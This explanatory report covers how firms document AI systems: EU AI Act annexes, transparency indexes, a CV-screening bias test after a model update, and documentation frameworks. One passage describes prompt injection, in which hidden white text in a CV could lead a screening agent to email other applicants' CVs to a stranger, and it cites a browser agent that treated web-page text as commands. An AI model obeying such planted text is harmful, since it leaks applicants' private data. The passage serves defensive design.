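The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models such as this one. Their providers must keep the documentation listed in Annex XI, provide it to authorities on request, and give integrators the information listed in Annex XII.

| Information | Authorities (Annex XI) | Integrators (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Intended tasks, acceptable uses, licence | Yes | Yes |
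| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type, origin and curation of the data | Yes, in more detail | Yes |
| Maximum input size, related software versions | Not listed | Yes |
| Training methods, design choices and reasons | Yes | Not listed |
| What the model is designed to optimise for | Yes | Not listed |
| Evaluation results | Yes | Not listed |
| Computing resources and energy used in training | Yes | Not listed |

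The recruitment study calls Annex XII a strict subset of Annex XI. That is nearly right, but Annex XII adds a few practical details that integrators need. The important difference is that the model provider has to explain the model's training objective only to the authorities, even though Annex IV will require the firm to state what its own system is designed to optimise for.

Both annexes set minimum requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that integrators must receive enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and meet their own duties under the Act. The firm could reasonably argue that this includes bias test results. But according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 53 AI Act Obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, the duty to inform integrators is subject to the protection of trade secrets, so the model provider could refuse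 on that ground.

A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, makes the duty more specific. AGORA's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) reproduces the part on documentation. Signatories agree to update their documentation when a model changes and to keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. They also agree to answer an integrator's request for necessary information within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances and again subject to trade secrets. The firm should therefore send precise questions, such as "which tests compared the model's treatment of men and women, and with what results?", and explain which of its legal duties each answer would help it meet.

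The Code adds more requirements for models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their providers must document evaluations and adversarial tests, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Under the Code's Safety and Security chapter, providers also assess dangers such as loss of control or help with biological weapons, and report to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This work could prevent a catastrophe, but the recruitment firm learns little from it about whether the model scores CVs fairly.

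The rules for model providers took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since 2 August 2026. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The July 2026 amendments did not roll back any rules already in force, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes. The firm's own high-risk duties for recruitment begin on 2 December 2027. Until then, it can ask for Annex XII information but doesn't need the Annex IV file that the information would go into. Employment, discrimination and data protection laws already apply to the tool.

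### What companies publish

Many large developers publish system cards or similar documents. According to *Blueprints of Trust*, OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards focus on capabilities, limitations and safety tests, including some by outside evaluators. Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products, and Google relies more on model cards. These documents have no common format, so the firm can't easily compare two possible suppliers.

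*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) makes that comparison for 13 companies. A company gets one point for each of 100 facts it discloses adequately. Of these, 34 are about the resources used to build its main model, 30 are about the model and its release, and 36 are about the model's use. Seven companies submitted their own reports. For the other six, the researchers searched public documents with help from an AI agent.

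| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that these two share nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks.

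The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41, but the real decline was smaller. Only nine of the 100 criteria stayed the same, and the researchers deliberately made several stricter. All the companies in the 2024 index had also submitted reports. Some of the decline is real, since AI21 Labs, for instance, stopped disclosing how much computing power it used in training.

The pattern within the scores is more useful to the firm. Companies usually publish results for capabilities and risks, but they say much less about their methods, and training data is among the subjects they disclose least. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so a published score may partly reflect memorized test material. Choosing an open model doesn't guarantee a better record, since the open developers DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

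The index covers models that were current in May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, so the firm must check the documents that describe the version it uses. The firm should look first at a few of the 100 criteria, including the training objective, the rules for naming and retiring versions, and the change log.

Information about complete agents is scarcer still. Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 facts about each of 30 agents, using public information up to the end of 2025 and corrections from developers. Eight of the facts concerned safety, and 135 of the resulting 240 entries were empty. Agents for businesses, the category closest to the recruitment tool, had the largest share missing, at 66 per cent. Only four of the 30 agents had a system card that covered the agent as well as the model. Only four developers gave substantive comments on their entries, and some may have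 run tests without publishing them, but a customer can't rely on tests it doesn't know about.

### An update to the model

Suppose the model provider starts serving a new version under the model name that the firm's software requests. The new version writes better code and scores higher on general benchmarks, and the firm's program and prompt stay the same.

The firm keeps 400 pairs of invented CVs for such occasions. The CVs in each pair are identical, except that one includes a two-year career break to care for a child.

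| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Shortlisted without a break | 200 of 400 (50%) | 212 of 400 (53%) |
| Shortlisted with a break | 192 of 400 (48%) | 156 of 400 (39%) |
| Pairs where only the CV without a break passes | 30 | 62 |
| Pairs where only the CV with a break passes | 22 | 6 |

If the break made no difference, the last two rows should be about equal. Calling them b and c, a simple test for whether chance could explain the gap is

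z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

A z above about 2 is unlikely to be due to chance. The old model's z is 8/√52 = 1.1, which could easily be chance, while the new model's is 56/√68 = 6.8. Because a language model can give different scores to the same CV, the firm should score each CV several times and use the average.

Employers might not notice this change. If one applicant in ten has had such a break, the overall share of applicants on the shortlist rises slightly, from 49.8 to 51.6 per cent. The recruiter wouldn't correct it either, because the tool never passes on the rejected CVs.

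Once the high-risk rules apply, an unplanned update that makes the tool less fair could also require a new conformity assessment, because the Act's definition of a substantial modification doesn't depend on who makes the change. The firm wouldn't know it needed one unless it tested the updated tool.

The simplest protection is version pinning, which means requesting an exact, dated version of the model instead of a name that always refers to the newest one. The firm should do this wherever it can, but providers eventually retire old versions. They can also change the software around a pinned model, or run it with less precise numbers to save money, a technique called quantisation. The firm could compare hashes to detect a change in a downloaded model's file, but with a hosted model it has to rely on the provider's version label.

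Pinning also preserves old faults, so the firm needs a routine for changing versions. It could run the 400 pairs on the pinned version every week, to detect changes it wasn't told about, and on any new version before switching. It should write down the pass marks beforehand, as a medical device maker does in a change control plan. Some platforms don't allow this. For example, Staufer and colleagues report that HubSpot's Breeze, a tool for building business agents, selects the model automatically.

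### A newly connected tool

The system can also gain new capabilities while the model stays the same. Suppose the firm lets customers connect other software through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard that 20 of the 30 agents in the index support. An employer's administrator could then switch on web search and access to the recruiters' email without the firm changing any code.

Web search can undo the first safeguard, which deletes the applicant's name. Her job title and employer may be enough for the model to find her online, along with a photograph and the news that she is pregnant. The filter in step 4 would block an answer that mentioned the pregnancy, but it would not detect a score that was lower because of it.

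Letting the tool send email makes an existing weakness more dangerous. An applicant can hide instructions in white text on a white page, an attack called prompt injection. Before, the worst likely result was one inflated score, but now the hidden text might get the model to email other people's CVs to a stranger.

Such attacks already happen to real products. In 2025 security researchers found that Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, could treat malicious text on a web page as commands. Staufer and colleagues warn buyers and regulators that documentation that covers only the model can give false assurance, because an agent's risks depend on its tools and how much it is allowed to do without human involvement.

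The firm can handle this better than it can handle a model update, because it controls which connections its software accepts. Its architecture description should list the permitted tools, what each may read or change, and which actions, including sending email, need a person's approval. The firm should retest the whole system whenever it adds to the list, even if the model has passed every earlier test.

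### Why model providers withhold details

Companies withhold these details mainly to protect trade secrets. A rival could learn a lot from the exact mix of training data or the weight of each reward signal. Contracts can also prevent disclosure, and Wan and colleagues generally gave companies the point if they explained that a contract stopped them. Details about data can invite lawsuits, such as the copyright suit Anthropic paid $1.5 billion to settle. Precise descriptions of safeguards could also help attackers bypass them.

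Ten of the 23 companies that Wan and colleagues approached are missing from the index. One said it didn't consider itself an AI developer, another that its team was too busy, and a third that this kind of transparency didn't suit a company that sells to businesses. The last excuse is hard to accept because the three highest scorers all sell mainly to businesses. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that such companies earned about five times as many points as the others for disclosing how they built their models.

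Trade secrets and security are good reasons for a provider to keep some details private, but not to replace a model without notice or refuse to describe in general terms what it was trained to do. A firm choosing between two suitable models should give significant weight to which provider answers questions about training and replacement.

### Contracts and confidential audits

The Act will require a written agreement between the firm and its model provider, but there is no standard text for it yet. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms, but the recruitment study found none so far. Sample clauses exist, including a set for public buyers drafted with the Commission's support.

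A firm of 25 people has little power to negotiate with a company that serves millions of customers, so it should ask for a few things the provider can easily supply. These could be written permission to use the model in recruitment, 60 days' notice before the provider changes or withdraws a version, a list of what changed, and any known results on bias. The notice is probably the most valuable, because it gives the firm time to run its own tests.

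If the model's developer won't disclose some information even under contract, an independent auditor could read the full development record in confidence and answer specific questions about it. For example, the auditor could check whether the training data included past hiring decisions, or whether any reward signal favoured confident language, which might benefit applicants who boast. The auditor would publish short answers for a named version of the model, and every integrator could use them.

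The AI Office already has a similar power. Companies that have signed the Code agree to give it the documentation it needs to assess a high-risk system built by someone else. But the AI Office has no general duty to pass this documentation on to the integrator, so an authority investigating a complaint could learn facts that the integrator needed when it designed the tool.

Confidential audits have weaknesses too. The provider would probably pay the auditor, which would give the auditor a reason to be lenient. Each new version of the model would need new answers, and the auditor wouldn't know how the model behaves with the firm's prompt and the employer's criteria. The auditor's answers would mainly help the firm decide what to test. For example, if the training data included past hiring decisions, the firm should check whether the model favours the kinds of people employers used to hire.

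## Which frameworks cover development, operation or both

The recruitment firm doesn't have to invent its own format for these records, because many frameworks already exist. Some cover only a model's development, others mainly cover its use, and few cover both in detail.

The frameworks also differ in what they prescribe. Some list what a document must contain, and others set out a process, specifying who must do what and when. Suppose the provider of the power-grid fault detector completes a questionnaire about its training data. The answers give an assessor useful facts, but completing the questionnaire doesn't oblige the provider to update them after retraining. Another provider might follow a process standard and review its risks every quarter, yet have no record of the loss function because the standard doesn't mention it.

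### Frameworks that prescribe content

Lucaj and colleagues, in their review of documentation methods, call the datasheet the de facto standard for describing data. They say it covers purpose, composition, processes, distribution, maintenance and impact. A model card for the apple sorter could give its accuracy for each variety and warn against using it on pears, with only a line or two about training.

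AI FactSheets cover a whole service. They are inspired by the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its product meets a standard. They add provenance, safety and security to the subjects of a model card, so they are more useful than a datasheet or model card for describing a system in operation.

An AI bill of materials adds models and datasets to the bill of materials that software companies already use to list every component in a program, with its version and supplier. The two main formats support these additions, CycloneDX since version 1.5 in 2023 and SPDX since version 3.0 in 2024. Programs can read these lists, which helps with a weakness in the templates by Lucaj's group, where references from a dataset to the systems that use it are optional. If each of the forty packing plants had a bill of materials, a developer who found wrong labels in a dataset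 could search all forty lists for it. But the lists wouldn't explain why the developers chose that dataset, or what happens at a plant when the camera fails.

### Frameworks that prescribe a process

The *AI Risk Management Framework*, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is the best-known American process framework. It is voluntary and applies to the design, development, use and evaluation of AI. Its four functions are govern (set policies and responsibilities), map (work out the context and the risks), measure, and manage.

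NIST is revising its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023). In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. This need not change which phases the framework covers, but it could leave fewer prompts to check how a system treats different groups.

Three international standards from 2023 also prescribe processes. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a management system, meaning the policies, roles and reviews an organisation uses to run its AI work. ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on applying ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, to AI. ISO/IEC 5338 adapts existing software and systems engineering standards to describe the processes of the AI life cycle. The processes it adds include preparing data and continuing to validate a model in use.

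An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers how an organisation manages AI, not any individual product. A hospital that sees a vendor's certificate learns that the vendor has procedures for managing its data, but the hospital still has to request the records for the sepsis model it wants to buy.

The AI Assessment Catalog from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS combines a process with required content. It came out in German in 2021 and in English in 2023. The assessor first describes the application and analyses its risks in six areas, such as fairness and reliability. The developers then set targets and document the measures they took to meet them. The catalog sorts these measures into data, the AI component, its embedding in the surrounding system, and operation. This makes the results easy to divide between a development record and an architecture description.

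### The new guidance for American banks

American bank regulators were issuing guidance on statistical models as early as 1997, when the subject was credit scoring. The best-known version, SR 11-7 from 2011, is no longer in force. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced it on 17 April 2026. The same day, the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 2011 guidance along with the old credit-scoring guidance and a booklet on model risk. (The OCC, or Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.)

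The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* covers development well and also addresses operation. It recommends starting with a clear statement of the model's purpose, then testing the model on data from other periods, comparing alternative methods, and having independent experts review the important choices. These experts need enough standing in the bank to get things changed. Similar standing would have helped the testers who found GPT-4o slightly "off". Once the model is in use, the bank compares its predictions with actual outcomes and watches for changes in its products, customers and markets.

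The guidance is much weaker on the rest of the running system. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Suppose a model puts an applicant's chance of default at 6 per cent, and a separate rule refuses everyone above 5 per cent. The guidance covers the prediction but may not cover the rule. It has only two sentences on documentation, and neither lists what to record. It also defines model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences, which is narrower than harm in Guide 51.

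Banks don't have to follow the model risk guidance, and regulators won't criticise them merely for departing from it, although they can still act against illegal or unsafe practices. The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objected that bankers would have to sort out many concerns about AI themselves.

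The OCC has since filled part of that gap. Its bulletin *Super Intelligence* (4 November 2026) announced a framework to help OCC examiners evaluate how banks use AI. The bulletin covers ordinary chatbots too, because the OCC now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists what a bank may document before deployment and after each material change. The list includes what the system is and isn't for, who may start it, which data and other systems it can reach, what actions it can take, and when a person may need to review or suspend it. The list is a good start on architecture and environment descriptions, and the recruitment firm could use it for its tool.

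The framework also suggests rating a system's risk by the consequences of failure and the amount of human oversight rather than by how advanced the technology is. A simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026). April's guidance could exclude that agent because it merely follows rules. The two texts therefore work best together, though neither creates duties for banks.

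### Coverage compared

In the table, "yes" means a framework calls for specific facts or actions on a subject. "Part" means it covers the subject only in general terms or in some cases, and "no" means someone could follow the whole framework without addressing the subject.

| Framework | Prescribes | Training data | Model and learning method | Evaluation | Architecture | Environment | Monitoring | Change control |
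|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheets (2021) | Content | Yes | No | No | No | Part | No | Part |
| Model cards (2019) | Content | Part | Part | Yes | No | Part | No | No |
| AI FactSheets (2019) | Content | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Part |
| AI bills of materials | Content | Part | Part | Part | Part | Part | No | Part |
| EAM Diagrams (2025) | Content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
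| RAD-AI (2026) | Content | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
| TechOps (2025) | Content | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part |
| Fraunhofer AI Assessment Catalog (2021) | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules (amended 2026) | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| FDA change control plans (2025) | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Part | Yes |
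| UL 4600, for driverless vehicles | Both | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 (2023) | Process | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Process | Yes | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Process | Part | Part | Part | Part | Yes | Yes | Part |
| ISO/IEC 5338 (2023) | Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes |
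| US bank guidance (April 2026) | Process | Yes | Yes | Yes | Part | Part | Yes | Part |
| OCC examiner framework (November 2026) | Process | Part | Part | Yes | Part | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Many of these ratings are judgement calls, and a "yes" means less in some rows than in others. ISO/IEC 5338 covers almost everything, but a company can follow it without producing anything outsiders can read. A model card covers far less but gives readers test results.

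Which frameworks a firm combines matters more than how many it uses. EAM Diagrams describe a system thoroughly at one moment but don't cover monitoring or later changes, so the firm also needs a process to keep them current. A firm of 25 people would probably do best with one template and one process, since adopting five frameworks would mean writing the same facts in five places.

### RAD-AI: extending an architecture document

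RAD-AI, by Larsen and Moghaddam, makes eight additions to arc42, a 12-section template, and three to the C4 diagrams. The most useful additions are the model registry, a data pipeline view and an operations view.

The data pipeline view follows data from collection through training to use, including any output that feeds back into later training. Each stage has a check with a limit and a consequence. For example, if more than 1 per cent of the values are missing, the pipeline might either stop or raise an alarm and continue.

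The operations view is the only entirely new section. It covers four subjects:

- what engineers monitor, and the limits that trigger an alarm
- what triggers retraining, and who approves it
- how a new version goes into use, for instance by first running silently beside the old one
- when engineers restore an earlier version, and how many old versions they keep

RAD-AI can also record problems that spread between components. In Larsen and Moghaddam's hypothetical transport network, drift makes a safety monitor raise false alarms, and the route planner then diverts passengers unnecessarily. A diagram of the data flows shows that the planner depends on the monitor. The template also has a place for requirements that apply to several components. In one example, if three or more inputs shift by over two standard deviations for more than 12 hours, the components that depend on them must switch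 to their fallbacks within two hours.

Six practicing software architects scored the templates against ten categories of information from Annex IV of the EU AI Act. A template got 2 points for a category if it had a dedicated place for that information, 1 if it had a place without enough detail about AI, and 0 if it had none. The table gives the most common score in each category and the average total.

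| Annex IV category | arc42 | arc42 with RAD-AI | C4 | C4 with RAD-AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General description | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| System elements and development process | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Design and architecture | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Data | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Training methods | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Risk management | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Changes over the life cycle | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Performance measures | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
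| Human oversight | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Monitoring after release | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Average total, out of 20 | 7.3 | 18.5 | 5.2 | 14.6 |

RAD-AI's full marks for data suggest that an architecture document can hold part of a development record. Training methods got only 1 point because RAD-AI covers them mainly through its decision records and leaves the rest to other documents. In practice, RAD-AI is an architecture description that links to parts of a development record, with a model card for each model and a similar card for each data source.

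A single document might still be able to hold both kinds of record. Larsen and Moghaddam could have added a ninth section for the loss function and optimiser, and the architects would probably have given it 2 points. The stronger arguments for separate documents are that different people know each set of facts and that the two sets change at different speeds.

The six architects' totals had a standard deviation of about 0.5 for both versions of arc42. With six raters, this means no total can be much more than one point from the average, so every architect must have scored the extended version at least about nine points higher. That is very unlikely to be chance, so the number of raters isn't the main weakness.

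Larsen and Moghaddam acknowledge that their evaluation was circular, because they listed the gaps in the old templates, wrote additions to fill them, and then had the architects score whether the gaps were filled. A hundred architects would probably have given much the same answer. The architects also scored the templates rather than completed documents, so the score of 18.5 doesn't measure whether busy engineers would fill in the new parts or whether an authority would accept the result. Larsen and Moghaddam also say that a high score doesn't make a document legally sufficient.

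Larsen and Moghaddam also tried the templates on public descriptions of AI platforms at Uber and Netflix, using ten concerns such as drift detection and retraining. For each company, the standard templates fully covered none and partly covered two, while RAD-AI fully covered eight and partly covered two. The totals are the same for both companies, but the gaps are not, although Larsen and Moghaddam call them "identical". The standard templates partly covered the tracking of technical debt at Uber and the tracing of data at Netflix. This comparison is weaker evidence than the architects' scores because Larsen and Moghaddam did the rating themselves.

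RAD-AI isn't ready for the recruitment tool. It suits models that a company trains on its own data. Larsen and Moghaddam leave prompt versions, document search and output filters for later work, so the firm would have to add all three itself.

### TechOps: three templates and fifteen interviews

TechOps, by Lucaj and colleagues, has separate templates for data, models and applications. The model template covers training in more detail than RAD-AI does, with entries for the training method, duration, computing resources, hyperparameters and any attempts to reduce bias. The application template covers how the system handles errors, how people can override it, and what the company does after an incident.

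Lucaj's group tested the templates by completing one example of each. The model example is the program that extracts customers' silhouettes for clothing sizes. The data example is a set of skin-tone labels for customers' photographs. Its documentation shows that most of the customers have light skin, and from this, developers can tell that a system might work less well for people with darker skin. The application example is a system that uses cameras and sensors on building sites to spot missing protective equipment or people in dangerous areas.

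These examples show that the templates can hold useful information, but not how well someone uninvolved in TechOps could use them. The skin-tone labels, for instance, come from an earlier fairness study by Loosley, who also helped create TechOps.

The interviews are a better test. Lucaj and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including nine researchers, two senior developers and a data scientist, and revised the templates three times. The first revision added explanations of why certain facts matter. The second dealt with trade secrets, and the third explained the legal terms and who should fill in which parts.

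| Finding | Interviewees |
|---|---|
| Didn't know the AI Act's documentation requirements | 13 |
| Worried about duplicated information | 8 |
| Worried that the full templates would overwhelm someone with one task | 7 |
| Found TechOps easier to follow technically than existing templates | 5 |
| Didn't see why they should record hyperparameters | 2 |

The last complaint shows that a blank field isn't enough. Lucaj and colleagues answered it with the example of a loan approval model. If developers tune the model's settings only for the best AUC, it may approve fewer people from a disadvantaged group because they resemble applicants the bank rejected in the past. An engineer who has read this example is more likely to record the settings properly.

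When interviewees worried about trade secrets, Lucaj and colleagues suggested describing the type of model without disclosing the fine-tuning strategy or the optimisation method. That is reasonable for copies that go to customers, but the choice of optimiser can affect what a model forgets during fine-tuning, so a company that left it out of its own record would lose information it might need after an accident. The company should record everything internally and remove trade secrets only from the copies it shares.

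Lucaj and colleagues found some interviewees through earlier ones, which tends to produce a group with similar views. They also wanted to recruit auditors, but none of the 15 interviewees has that role. They report no measurements of how long the templates take to complete or whether an authority would accept them, though they concede that such thorough documentation takes a lot of time and may be hard to keep up.

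Larsen and Moghaddam plan a more demanding study of RAD-AI, in which 10 to 15 architects will document real systems. It will measure how complete the documents are, how long they take to write and how useful the architects find them. A more informative test for risk assessment would start with a system that has ten known faults, some from training and some from the running software. One group of assessors would get a RAD-AI document, another would get TechOps templates and a third would get the company's ordinary files. Counting the faults each group found would show which format helps and whether it does better on one kind of fault than the other.
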